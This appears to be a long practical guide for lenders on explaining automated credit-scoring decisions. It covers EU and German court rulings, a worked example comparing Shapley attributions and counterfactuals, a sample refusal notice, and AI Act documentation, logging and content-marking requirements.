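A complete account of a score may be too long to understand, but shortening it leaves things out. If the lender rewards only brevity, it may get worse explanations. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) damaged explanations by known amounts and checked which quality measures detected the damage. The complexity and sparseness measures, which reward explanations that concentrate on few features, rated the damaged versions as better.

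They measure what a short explanation loses by adding up the effects it assigns to each feature and checking how well the total reproduces the model's predictions on new cases. Such a sum can't express combinations, for example that debt counts for more when the credit history is short. If the features are independent of one another, the best possible sum falls short by exactly the part of the model that no feature-by-feature explanation can capture. Income and debt usually aren't independent, so a lender can't interpret its own result that precisely.

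The practical solution is to give two or three reasons in the letter and a longer breakdown if the applicant asks for one. The letter may omit factors, but every factor it names must have played a part, and it must not put a minor one first. If a combination of inputs decided the case, the letter should name that combination.

### Whether an explainable model has to be less accurate

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, calls it a myth that a readable model is necessarily less accurate, though vendors may tell the lender it would be. The paper describes DARPA's graph of the trade-off between readability and accuracy as fictional, and argues that such a smooth trade-off is atypical for data with meaningful features, which a loan application arguably has. It also argues that belief in the trade-off discourages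 researchers from trying to build readable models.

The results for credit are mixed. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) notes that logistic regression is still the default in regulated retail lending, but cites a 2015 benchmark of 41 methods by Lessmann and colleagues in which ensembles, which combine many models, gained 3 to 5 AUC points. This means that, given a random defaulter and a random borrower who repays, they ranked the defaulter as riskier 3 to 5 more times in every hundred. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) used a black-box model to select 10 features from the Lending Club loan data and then trained readable models on them. These performed comparably to the black box with 88.5% fewer features, though only one dataset was tested.

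The newest broad comparison favours black-box models. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the October 2026 leaderboard of TabArena, a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets. Elo is a rating based on head-to-head results, as in chess. The last column is the average gap to the best method on each dataset, so lower is better.

| Method | Readable? | Elo | Gap to best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear models | Yes, with few inputs | 988 | 33.8% |
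| Explainable boosting machine, which mostly adds up one curve per input | Yes | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | No | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| Kumo-Tabular, the top-rated method | No | 1,957 | 4.4% |

Moving from a linear model to an explainable boosting machine closes far more of the gap than moving from there to XGBoost. Rudin's argument holds up fairly well against the black boxes that were common in 2018, but less well against the current leaders, many of which are neural networks pretrained on many tables. In *TabArena* (2025), the explainable boosting machine was 8 percentage points behind the top-rated method on the same measure, and it is now 16 behind. However, these figures are averages over many kinds of data, and the linear models don't have the specially prepared inputs that a bank's scorecard uses, so the loss on a particular loan book could be much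 smaller.

A lender also can't look up which readable model to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, the type of task that includes predicting default. People won't necessarily understand a readable model, either. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes research on real policy tasks that found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, and no inherent explainability advantage for readable models.

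The lender should therefore train several readable models and the best available black box on its own past loans, test them all on later loans, and estimate what the difference in performance is worth in avoided defaults. If the difference is small, a readable model is the better choice, because the lender can read the reasons for its decisions directly from the model. If the lender chooses the black box, it should record the measured difference in the technical file and budget for testing the explanations.

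## Explaining a decision to the person it affects

The leading EU judgment on explaining automated decisions began with a refused mobile phone contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. An Austrian operator turned the customer down because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency, had automatically rated her credit as insufficient. The customer, called CK in the court papers, wanted to know why. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union used her case to interpret the GDPR's right to information about the logic of automated decisions. That interpretation also binds national courts hearing similar disputes about refused loans.

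### One customer, two results

The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had scored CK, and the company appealed, citing trade secrets. It had already given CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data about her had "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found that she couldn't understand from this how the score was produced. The company disclosed nothing more. But the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, so CK went back to court.

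The second court noticed that CK's credit standing was very good according to the score and other information she had received, yet the operator had refused her because it was supposedly poor. The company seemed to have calculated one result for her and another for the operator. A court-appointed expert said that CK needed her data, the formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that produce the same value. The expert said the company should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check all this.

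The Court of Justice didn't adopt the expert's list. It held that:

- The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, however complex the calculation.
- A complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
- It may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The national court decides whether it is.
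- If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which decides how much she may see. A national rule that generally denies access in such cases is invalid.

The words "actually applied" matter most to someone drafting a refusal letter. At least for decisions covered by the GDPR's rules on automated decision-making, those words rule out a justification that the model never used, which the ISO/IEC definition allows. If there really were two results, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain the difference between them. Our lender can avoid that problem by basing its letter on the score that triggered the refusal, not on a simplified calculation made for customers.

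The Court gave CK less help with checking the explanation. She has a right to verify her own data, but no direct right to the other scores that the expert considered necessary. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on the consumer law blog recent-ecl, points out that consumers still can't get the weighting directly when a company calls it secret.

### How much detail later courts have required

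The German regional court LG Bayreuth gave the most concrete order two months later, in *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025). A woman had applied to several banks for loans of about 2,500 to 3,000 euros, and all of them had refused. The court ordered a credit agency to state, for each score it had sent to these banks, which data it had used and what the score would have been without each item. If leaving out similar items one at a time doesn't change the score, the agency must leave them out together and report the combined effect.

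An explanation that lists only the separate effect of each factor can mislead. Suppose a model deducts 50 points in total, however many payments someone has missed. For a person who has missed two, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, so the list would suggest that missed payments didn't count, even though removing both would raise the score by 50 points.

The court also awarded the woman 3,000 euros for her sense of powerlessness, partly because she couldn't know which data counted against her or how she should behave. It thought she might well have been refused the loans even if the agency had followed the rules.

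A higher court, the OLG Nürnberg, was satisfied with much less in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), a notice that it intended to dismiss an appeal. It was enough that the agency had told a man which data it held and used, whether each kind had counted for or against him, and roughly how strongly. The court also expected him to prove that a lender had relied decisively on the score, whereas the Bayreuth court presumed this because banks pay for the scores. The man had two payment defaults and an entry in the public register of debtors, so lenders had other reasons to turn him down.

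The administrative court in Wiesbaden took a position closer to Bayreuth's in late 2025. In 2018 a bank had refused a woman a 5,000-euro loan after SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit agency, gave her a score of 85.96% and classed her risk as significantly increased to high, although she had no negative payment entries. *Newsletter Datenschutz* (2026), from the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, reports that the court let SCHUFA keep its algorithm secret but required it to describe how it treated her data in particular. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, SCHUFA must also rank the factors by influence, say why they predict repayment, and explain how changes would alter the score. The court gave permission to appeal.

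Austrian courts have since limited who can demand such an explanation. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, the Federal Administrative Court ordered a credit agency in August 2025 to explain the procedures it had actually applied. But in a different case, the highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), overturned a similar order. A mail-order company had looked up a man's score, but the lower court had never established whether anyone then made a decision about him, and the possibility of one wasn't enough. On the same day, according to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, the court held that general economic statistics used in a score aren't the person's own data. It didn't decide whether an agency has to disclose them when it explains its logic.

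Most of these disputes are about whether a credit agency's score decided the outcome, since the agency can argue that the lender made the decision. A lender that automatically refuses everyone below a pass mark can't make that argument. In its refusal letter, it should tell the applicant whether the score decided the outcome and which agency supplied data, because the applicant may need that evidence to get an explanation from the agency. The German courts haven't settled how much an explanation must include, so the lender would be safest giving what the Bayreuth and Wiesbaden courts require. For most models, this takes only a few extra calculations per refusal.

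### The refused applicant's score

Suppose our lender's model gives safer applicants higher scores, and that 620 passes. The score is the sum of:

- 600 points to start with
- 2 × (annual income in thousands of euros − 30)
- −40 × (number of missed payments)
- 5 × (years at current address − 3)
- −20 if the applicant has a missed payment and has also lived at the address for under three years.

Our applicant earns 35,000 euros, has one missed payment, and has lived at her address for two years. Her score is therefore:

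600 + 10 − 40 − 5 − 20 = 545

She is 75 points short. The last deduction makes her score harder to explain because it depends on two inputs together. A missed payment lowers the score by 40 points for someone with a settled address and by 60 for someone who moved recently.

A feature attribution needs a baseline to compare the applicant with, either another applicant or an average. Our baseline here is an applicant who earns 30,000 euros, has no missed payments, has lived at the same address for three years, and scores 600. Our applicant scores 55 points lower, and the attribution has to show how much of that difference comes from each input.

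### Dividing the points between the inputs

The simplest method is to give our applicant the baseline's value for one input at a time and see what happens to her score.

| Change | New score | Apparent effect of her own value |
|---|---|---|
| Income from 35,000 to 30,000 | 535 | +10 |
| Missed payments from one to none | 605 | −60 |
| Years at address from two to three | 570 | −25 |
| Total | | −75 |

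The total should be −55, but it comes to −75 because removing either the missed payment or the short stay cancels the joint deduction, so the method counts the full 20 points twice, once for each. Starting from the baseline and introducing each of her values on its own instead leaves the joint deduction out, because neither the missed payment nor the short stay triggers it alone. The effects are then +10, −40 and −5, which add up to −35.

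Shapley values solve this by averaging. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed to it. Applied to a score, the method starts with the baseline applicant and replaces the inputs one after another with our applicant's values, noting the change in the score at each step. It repeats this for every possible order and averages the changes. Three inputs can come in six orders:

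| Order | Income | Missed payment | Years at address | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment before years (3 orders) | +10 | −40 | −25 | −55 |
| Years before missed payment (3 orders) | +10 | −60 | −5 | −55 |
| Average of all six | +10 | −50 | −15 | −55 |

Whichever of the two factors comes second triggers the joint deduction and is assigned all 20 points. Each comes second in half of the orders, so each averages 10 points. The Shapley values always add up to the gap, which makes them convenient for logs and for ranking reasons. But the equal split is a convention, and nothing in the lender's data shows that the missed payment is responsible for half of the joint deduction.

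The calculation also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three inputs give 8 combinations of her values and the baseline's, while 40 give more than a trillion. For models with many inputs, software therefore either estimates the result or uses shortcuts that depend on the model's structure.

A Shapley value can mislead an applicant even when the arithmetic is right. If the letter says that the missed payment lowered her score by 50 points, she will expect a score of 595 without it, but she would get 605. The one-at-a-time figures don't have this problem as long as nobody adds them up, and they are essentially what LG Bayreuth ordered. The lender should therefore put recalculated scores in the letter and keep the Shapley values in the log.

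The Bayreuth method would tell our applicant that no single item explains her refusal, because the three recalculated scores, 535, 605 and 570, are all below 620. It wouldn't tell her what would have got her the loan. The lender also has to choose a baseline number to replace each item it leaves out, because a formula can't score a blank income.

### Choosing the baseline

The baseline applicant scored 600, so the lender would have refused that person too. The attribution above explains why our applicant scored lower than another refused applicant, which isn't what she wants to know. It also lists her income as a point in her favour, although a higher income would have helped her pass.

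Here are her Shapley values against four baselines, none of whom has a missed payment:

| Baseline applicant | Baseline score | Income | Missed payment | Years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 euros, three years | 600 | +10 | −50 | −15 |
| 30,000 euros, two years | 595 | +10 | −60 | 0 |
| 40,000 euros, three years | 620 | −10 | −50 | −15 |
| 30,000 euros, seven years | 620 | +10 | −50 | −35 |

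Every row is correct, so a lender could truthfully tell the same person that her income helped her or that it hurt her. In the second row, her short stay at the address disappears. A lender could hide an embarrassing factor by choosing the baseline afterwards, so it should fix one baseline in advance and record it.

An explanation of a refusal should use a baseline that passes, because it needs to show why she didn't pass. The last two rows show that this still leaves a choice of baseline. It is reasonable to average over applicants who only just passed. The official commentary on the US Regulation B accepts a comparison with applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, but it also accepts a comparison with all applicants.

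### Working out what would have led to approval

A counterfactual explanation starts from the result the applicant wanted. Suppose she had no missed payment but had still lived at her address for two years. Her score would be:

600 + 2 × (income − 30) − 5

To reach 620, she needs 25 points from the income term, which requires an income 12,500 euros above 30,000. The lender would have approved her if she had earned 42,500 euros and had no missed payment.

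This is only one of many counterfactuals:

| What would have been different | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 605 | Refused |
| No missed payment, income of 42,500 euros | 620 | Approved |
| No missed payment, five years at the address | 620 | Approved |
| Income of 72,500 euros | 620 | Approved |
| Thirteen years at the address | 620 | Approved |

Software that searches for counterfactuals usually looks for the smallest change, but someone has to decide how many thousand euros count as the same size of change as a year at the same address. That decision determines which advice people get. A counterfactual can also leave out a factor that affected the decision. If the lender mentions only the counterfactual with a higher income and no missed payment, the applicant never finds out that her address counted against her.

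The first row is worth including in her explanation even though it doesn't lead to approval. If the missed payment is a mistake in the credit agency's records, she may spend months getting it corrected, and this lender would still refuse her. Correcting it is still worthwhile because other lenders may see the same record.

### Advice that nobody can follow

A counterfactual doesn't necessarily give a person recourse, meaning steps they can take to get a better decision. Our applicant can't go back and make the payment on time, and she can't quickly reach 13 years at her address.

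A loan applicant can change some of the model's inputs through what she does, some change only with time, and others, such as her date of birth if the model used it, she can't influence. The lender should include this last kind when it gives reasons for its decision, but not when it advises her on how to improve her chances. If something people can't change counts against them, they need to know so that they can object.

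The calculation above changes over time. Suppose the lender counts missed payments for 12 months. If she doesn't move or miss another payment, then a year from now the old one will no longer count and she will have lived at her address for three years. She will then score 610 on her present income and will need an income of 40,000 euros to pass, instead of 42,500. Three years from now, she will pass without a raise. This timetable is more useful to her than the original counterfactual, and the lender can produce it using only the same formula.

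One change can also undo another. Suppose the missed payment no longer counts and she finds a job that pays 42,500 euros, but she has to move for it. Her years at the address fall to zero and her score is 610, so the lender refuses her although she did what the letter suggested. The formula treats income and address as separate, although a new job can change both. The lender should check its standard advice for conflicts like this and warn people about the obvious ones. It also has to say how long the advice is valid, because the next retraining may change the numbers.

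### When people try to beat the score

An applicant who knows the rules can improve her score without becoming more likely to repay. She might keep her parents' address on her application after moving out to avoid the joint deduction, or overstate her income to gain two points per thousand euros. Paying her bills on time would also improve her score, but the lender wants her to do that.

For each input, the lender can ask how an applicant could most easily improve it, and whether doing so would make repayment more likely. It can verify income with payslips. Length of residence is a weaker input by this test. In the Bayreuth case, the agency argued, unchallenged, that people who move often also often miss payments or are hard for creditors to reach, and the court saw nothing unlawful in counting previous addresses. But an address that changes only on paper doesn't help the lender predict repayment.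 If the lender can't verify the address, it should consider dropping the input instead of hiding the rule. The rule probably wouldn't stay secret for long, since anyone who compares enough refusal letters can work out most of a formula this simple.

Scoring rules can also discourage sensible behaviour. The new SCHUFA score counts all credit enquiries within 28 days as one. According to PwC Legal, this responds to concerns that people used to lose points for comparing offers from several lenders. Publishing the old rule would have given people a reason not to compare offers, so a lender should check its rules for this kind of effect before publishing them.

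### Making the model itself readable

SCHUFA introduced that score in March 2026. It uses twelve criteria instead of more than 250 possible factors, and each criterion is worth a published number of points. Fiedler (2026), in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*, reports that consumers can calculate the score themselves. According to SCHUFA, as cited in the consumer guide Biallo (2026), age, origin, gender and name don't affect the score.

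SCHUFA calls its new score the first completely transparent credit score in the world, and notes that individuals and companies now see the same score for the first time. Showing both the same score is an improvement. The agency in the Nuremberg case calculated its "basic score" only for people who asked about their own data and never sent it to companies, so the score those people saw couldn't have affected any company's decision.

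Publishing the points hasn't satisfied everyone. The German consumer federation vzbv (2026) collected complaints from people whose ratings had fallen from "very good" or "excellent" to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although neither their finances nor their payment behaviour had changed. One called the drop neither transparent nor justified. Complaints come from dissatisfied people, so they don't show how common this is, but they suggest that someone can recalculate her score and still not understand why the new rules treat her worse than the old ones did. A lender that publishes its points should also explain why each criterion helps to predict repayment, as the Wiesbaden court expects, and why it changed the old rules.

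Our lender's formula is simple enough to print as a five-line table with the applicant's figures filled in. The Court of Justice of the European Union objected to providing only a complex formula, so a short table with an explanation would probably be acceptable, though none of the later rulings tests this.

The lender could also make its model easier to explain by removing the joint deduction. Our applicant would then score 565. Against the first baseline, the one-at-a-time method and Shapley values would both give +10, −40 and −5, with nothing left over to divide. Before keeping the deduction, the lender should test how many defaults it helps avoid. If the number is very small, the deduction doesn't justify an extra paragraph in every letter.

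The three approaches let our applicant do different things:

| What she may want to do | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | Readable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find out what counted most against her | Yes, compared with the baseline | Only partly, as it may leave out inputs | Yes, with her figures filled in |
| Notice wrong data | Yes, if it shows her values | Only for the inputs it mentions | Yes, if it shows her values |
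| Find out what would lead to approval | No | Yes | Yes, by calculating |
| Compare plans of her own | No | Only those the lender worked out | Yes |
| Check the lender's arithmetic | No | No | Yes |
| Argue that an input shouldn't count | Yes, if the input appears | Only if it mentions the input | Yes |

A readable model is most useful to applicants who are willing to do the arithmetic, and many won't be. Even a lender with a readable model should therefore work out the main reasons for the decision and at least one route to approval for them. If the model isn't readable, the letter needs both an attribution and a counterfactual, because each makes up for what the other leaves out.

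### A notice for the refused applicant

The draft notice below lists her data, gives the reasons in order of importance, shows recalculated scores and explains how and when she could be approved. The reasons are ordered by comparing her with a baseline applicant who earns 40,000 euros and just passes. The notice contains no Shapley values. It offers the human review that Article 22 of the GDPR can require. Article 18 of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive also covers automated credit assessments, and recent-ecl connects it with the judgment. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026.

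> **Your application for a personal loan**
>
> We have refused your application. A computer model gave you a score of 545, and our system automatically refuses every application that scores below 620. No member of staff has reviewed the decision.
>
> We used this information to calculate your score:
>
> - Your income: 35,000 euros a year (from your application)
> - Missed payments in the past 12 months: one, to [company] in [month] (from [credit agency])
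> - Time at your current address: two years (from your application)
>
> These are the reasons for your score, starting with the most important:
>
> 1. You missed a payment. Without it, you would have scored 605, which is still below 620. People who have recently missed a payment are more likely to miss another.
> 2. You have lived at your address for less than three years. With three years, you would have scored 570. We deduct extra points when someone has both a missed payment and a recent change of address.
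> 3. Your income was too low to make up for the other two. Each additional 1,000 euros a year would have added 2 points.
>
> We would have approved your application if you had had no missed payment and an income of 42,500 euros.
>
> The missed payment will stop counting in [month]. If you apply a year from now, still live at the same address and have missed no other payments, you will score 610 with your present income and 620 with an income of 40,000 euros. If you move, your score will be lower. We will honour these figures until [date], as long as the information you give us is correct.
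>
> If any of the information above is wrong, you can tell us or [credit agency] and we will calculate your score again. You can also ask [name, telephone number, email address] to review the decision for free. [Name] can change it, and will consider anything you want to add, such as why you missed the payment. If you are still not satisfied, you can complain to [data protection authority].

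## Writing the documentation, notices and logs

To fill in a refusal notice like the one above, the lender needs a log of what the model did with the applicant's data, and documentation from the developers that explains why a missed payment lowers the score by 40 points. Firms create these and the other records in roughly this order: technical documentation, instructions for the deployer, an entry in a public register, notices to applicants, and the event log.

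### Technical documentation

The provider is responsible for the technical documentation, and its developers should draft most of it because they know why they made each choice. Annex IV of the AI Act lists the contents. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2024), the public draft of ISO/IEC 12792, is useful for finding gaps because it has headings for things developers easily forget. One is the model's dependence on other models. If the lender's model uses a credit agency's score as an input, its results may shift whenever the agency changes its formula. Another is comparison with alternative systems, where the provider could report how much less accurate a readable model would have been.

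Bad technical documentation is so generic that it could describe any credit model. It gives a single accuracy figure without a date or model version, and justifies the choice of algorithm only as "industry best practice". Teams can easily end up with documentation like this if they write it in the last week before release, when they may no longer remember why they chose to predict missed payments over two years instead of one.

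### Instructions for the deployer

The provider also writes the instructions for use. Here is an empty statement of the credit model's limits:

> The model may be less accurate for some groups of applicants. Users should apply appropriate judgement.

A loan officer can't act on this because she can't tell which applicants need a second look. A useful statement gives conditions of use and error rates by group (the figures are invented):

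> Use version 4.2 only for personal loans of up to 20,000 euros. Do not use it for mortgages or business loans. Refer anyone with less than a year of credit records in this country to a loan officer. Do not rely on a score if the credit agency's data is more than 30 days old. We tested this version on 20,000 loans granted in 2023, with a pass mark of 620. We do not know how it performs for people who were refused a loan that year, because we cannot observe whether they would have repaid.

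| Age | Borrowers who paid on time | Share the model would have refused | Borrowers who missed payments | Share the model would have approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 26 | 1,700 | 22% | 300 | 30% |
| 26 to 60 | 13,500 | 8% | 1,500 | 34% |
| Over 60 | 2,800 | 7% | 200 | 40% |
| All | 18,000 | 9% | 2,000 | 34% |

The model doesn't use age, but it would have refused 22% of the reliable borrowers under 26, compared with 9% overall, probably because young people earn less and move more often. The problem would not have been visible from the overall figure alone. With this table, the lender could send young applicants who narrowly fail to a loan officer instead of refusing them automatically. The number of borrowers in each group belongs in the table too, since 40% of 200 people is a much rougher estimate than 34% of 1,500.

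The instructions also have to explain how the deployer can collect, store and interpret the system's logs, which may otherwise be readable only by the vendor's engineers.

### The public register entry

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider of a credit scoring system to register it in a public, searchable EU database (Article 49 and Annex VIII). The entry includes the provider's contact details, the system's intended purpose, a concise description of its inputs and operating logic, and whether it is still on the market. Public authorities must also register their use of such systems, but a private lender that buys its model doesn't have to.

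A good entry might read: "Estimates how likely a personal loan applicant is to miss a payment within two years, using income, missed payments in the past 12 months and time at the current address." It would be worse to describe the system as "an AI-based solution for optimising credit processes". The provider must also upload the instructions for use, so a refused applicant could find the error rates for her age group there. Having to publish the instructions may tempt vendors to keep their statements of limits vague, so a lender should use the purchase contract to specify the table it wants.

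### Notices to the person

The deployer writes the notices about its decisions. The lender needs a notice for everyone who applies, in addition to the refusal notice. Before applicants submit their data, this notice should tell them that a model will score them, what kinds of data the model uses, whether a low score leads to automatic refusal, and how to get an explanation and a human review. An example of a bad notice is a sentence in the privacy policy such as "we may use automated technologies to improve our services".

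The provider of a chatbot must build the notice into the system. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 rule out notices buried in terms and conditions, as well as generic ones such as "this system uses LLMs". An AI agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. For example, if the lender's chatbot collects application data for a partner bank, it should name that bank.

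### Choosing which events to log

The AI Act requires logs but doesn't list the data they should contain. The most detailed European guidance is prEN 18229-1, the draft logging standard from May 2026, which may still change. It defines an event as a change of state or of a particular set of circumstances. An expected change that doesn't happen is also an event, so if a nightly update from the credit agency never arrives, the log should record that.

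The draft groups events by purpose. The examples here are for the credit model:

| Purpose of logging the event | Example |
|---|---|
| Analysing hazardous situations, including risks to fundamental rights (two classes in the draft) | Refusals of applicants under 26 double within a week |
| Noticing a potential substantial modification | Staff start scoring mortgage applications with the model |
| Monitoring the system after release | A borrower whom the model approved misses a first payment |
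| Helping the deployer monitor operation | A loan officer overrides a score |

Systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, have additional rules.

The provider starts from the risks when choosing which events to log. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* sets out five steps: define the system's purpose, conditions of use and planned changes; identify situations that could lead to a risk or a substantial modification; identify the conditions to check; decide what to log for each risk; and implement the logging. One risk for our lender is that a score is based on outdated credit records. The provider asks its developers whether an existing log would reveal this. If not, the provider could add the date of the agency's record to every entry, after weighing the cost. The European draft also provides for continual reassessment of the list of events. The provider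 has good reason to add an event if nobody can investigate a complaint from the existing log.

VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970, on which the European standard builds. Under that draft, routine operation, automated monitoring and human interventions can all trigger a log entry. When something fails, the log should record the error, any retries, the fallback, and whether the system notified the user. The lender's log could then record that the system couldn't reach the credit agency and substituted a default value for missed payments.

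### Keeping and protecting the log

The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs under their own control for at least six months, according to the articles reproduced by Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025). If a vendor runs the model on its own servers, the vendor may control most of the log, so the lender needs a contractual right to obtain it.

If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the European draft requires the logs to cover the period until the harm can be identified and attributed. A refused applicant can usually apply elsewhere, but someone who loses a flat because she couldn't borrow the deposit can't reverse that loss, and she may complain well after six months. The provider has to assess such cases and should record its conclusions. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, however, reserves long-term storage for logs that the firm needs for regulatory or legal purposes.

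Protecting the log means controlling who can read, write and delete entries. The developers of the credit model shouldn't be able to alter its log, because an investigation may concern their mistakes. The lender should also store applicants' names separately, so that someone analysing thousands of entries for errors can't see who the applicants are.

prEN 18229-1 defines traceability, for the purposes of the AI Act, as the ability to verify from the logs that the system conformed to the released version and stayed within its intended purpose. That doesn't include the reasons for a decision, so the lender has to add the inputs and the factors behind each score.

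### A sample log entry

This entry records the refusal in the previous section:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry number | 004182 |
| Event | Credit decision, routine operation |
| Time | 17 November 2026, 14:03:22 UTC |
| Application | A-58213 |
| Model | Personal loan score, version 4.2, with checksum of the model file |
| Income | 35,000 euros (application form, 17 November) |
| Missed payments, past 12 months | 1 (credit agency record of 16 November) |
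| Time at address | 2 years (application form, 17 November) |
| Missing or substituted inputs | None |
| Calculation | 600 + 10 − 40 − 5 − 20 = 545 |
| Pass mark and result | 620; refused automatically |
| Baseline for attribution | 40,000 euros, no missed payments, 3 years; score 620 |
| Shapley values | Income −10; missed payment −50; time at address −15 |
| Recalculated scores | 605 without the missed payment; 570 with 3 years at address |
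| Human involvement | None |
| Notice | Refusal template 7, sent 14:05:10, with checksum of the letter |
| Previous entry | Checksum of entry 004181 |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Each entry contains the checksum of the previous one, so an auditor can detect later changes if somebody outside the lender's control holds a recent checksum. Otherwise the lender could change an entry and recalculate all the checksums that follow. If the applicant asks for a review, the lender adds a new entry that refers to number 004182 and leaves the original unchanged.

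An auditor can rerun this case and check the letter against it only if the lender has also archived version 4.2 and the letter. The entry has to contain the actual values rather than a link to the customer database, because the applicant might have updated their income since then.

### Marking and labelling AI-generated content

Providers of generative AI systems must mark their systems' output. The main practical guide is the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). Signing the code is voluntary, and around 190 organisations had signed by 31 July, according to Paul, Weiss. Following it isn't conclusive proof that a firm complies with the law.

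The code generally requires two layers of marking for images, audio, video and text in files such as PDFs:

- Digitally signed metadata, which is information attached to the file that records that AI generated or changed the content. It is easy to read, but many ways of copying content leave it behind.
- An imperceptible watermark in the content itself, for example a pattern in the pixels of an image or in the choice of words in a text.

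Text in a chat window or on a website can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Text shorter than 200 tokens (about 150 words) is exempt because current methods can't watermark it reliably.

The provider must also supply a tool that detects its marks, in principle free of charge. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) treat marking without detection as non-compliant. People may currently have to try several providers' detectors in turn, but signatories have agreed to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027.

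A lender's credit score needs no mark, since the guidelines exclude short sequences of numbers. The refusal notice doesn't need one either if ordinary software fills in a fixed template from the log. If a language model writes each notice, the provider of that system must make sure its output is marked. The guidelines exempt grammar correction and AI translation but not AI summaries, so the marking rules also apply when a lender has a model condense its reasons into a shorter notice.

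Deployers have to label deepfakes, and some published text on matters of public interest, in a way that people can see or hear. For example, the lender would need a label for a realistic AI-generated video of its chief executive, but not for a private letter. The code offers free EU icons with the letters "AI" and the word "generated" or "modified". In user tests, icons with one of these words were clearer and easier to notice than icons without. People must be able to see the label without clicking on anything. Audio needs a spoken disclaimer or another recognisable sound at the start.

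Text that a competent person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility doesn't need a label. According to Paul, Weiss, a spell-check or cursory sign-off isn't enough, and the exception no longer applies if AI substantively edits the text after the review.

Marks have serious limits. Bontcheva and colleagues accept that no single technique meets all the legal requirements, and that text watermarks may be less reliable than others. Signatories can therefore restrict the detectors for these watermarks to verified experts, including journalists and researchers, which leaves ordinary readers unable to check a chatbot's text. Under the code, marks should survive changes such as paraphrasing, repeated translation and screenshots, but only as far as technically feasible. The code also calls for low error rates without giving a figure, and lets firms test against their own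 benchmarks until recognised ones exist. Tools for detecting unmarked AI content aren't mature enough to make up for these limits.

A missing mark therefore doesn't prove that a human made something. The content may be too short or too old to carry a mark, or someone may have removed it. A detected mark is better evidence of origin, but it doesn't show whether the content is true. For example, a language model could write a refusal letter that is correctly marked but gives the wrong reasons.

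### Whether people fill in the records and use them

The best evidence on documentation comes from *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), which analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and most often left the sections on limitations, evaluation and environmental impact empty. These cards are voluntary, so legally required documentation may be more complete, but a lender should still read a vendor's test results and statement of limits first.

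Making a record compulsory doesn't guarantee that it gets published. In *Use of AI in Government*, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee (2025) reported that public bodies had published only 33 records under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard by January 2025. The government had made the standard mandatory for central departments almost a year earlier. Thirty-three is very few for a whole government, but nobody outside government can tell how many tools should have had a record.

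New York City has a similar problem with private firms. Employers there that use certain automated hiring tools must publish a bias audit and notify candidates. Student investigators checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Employers largely decide whether the law covers their tools, so an outsider can't tell whether a firm without a notice is breaking the law. A register of all systems in use, including those a firm considers exempt, would make such gaps visible.

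There is less evidence on whether anyone uses the records. Liang and colleagues added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and weekly downloads rose moderately. This suggests that people notice documentation when they choose a model, but it doesn't show whether they follow the limits it states. A lender can check whether its own staff follow them by counting in its log how often they scored applicants whom the instructions exclude.

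## Testing whether an explanation is accurate and useful

A lender's refusal letter can give reasons that didn't produce the applicant's score, or accurate reasons that don't help the applicant understand the decision, so the lender needs a separate test for each fault. Readers can't see inside the model, so a plausible false reason could easily pass a survey of readers. Automated tests can compare the reasons with the model but can't measure whether people understand them. The automated tests should come first, because they are cheap and there is little point in studying how well people understand a false explanation.

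### Fidelity

To measure fidelity, a tester uses the explanation to predict what the model will do:

1. Take several thousand past applications, with plenty of scores near the pass mark.
2. Work out from the explanation alone what score each application should get.
3. Run the model on the same applications and compare.

Suppose the lender explains its model with a simplified formula that omits the 20-point deduction for having both a missed payment and a short stay at the current address. If the deduction affects 10% of applicants, the formula is wrong by only 2 points on average. R², a standard measure of how much of the variation in scores a formula reproduces, also looks excellent, at 98.4% if the scores have a standard deviation of 50 points.

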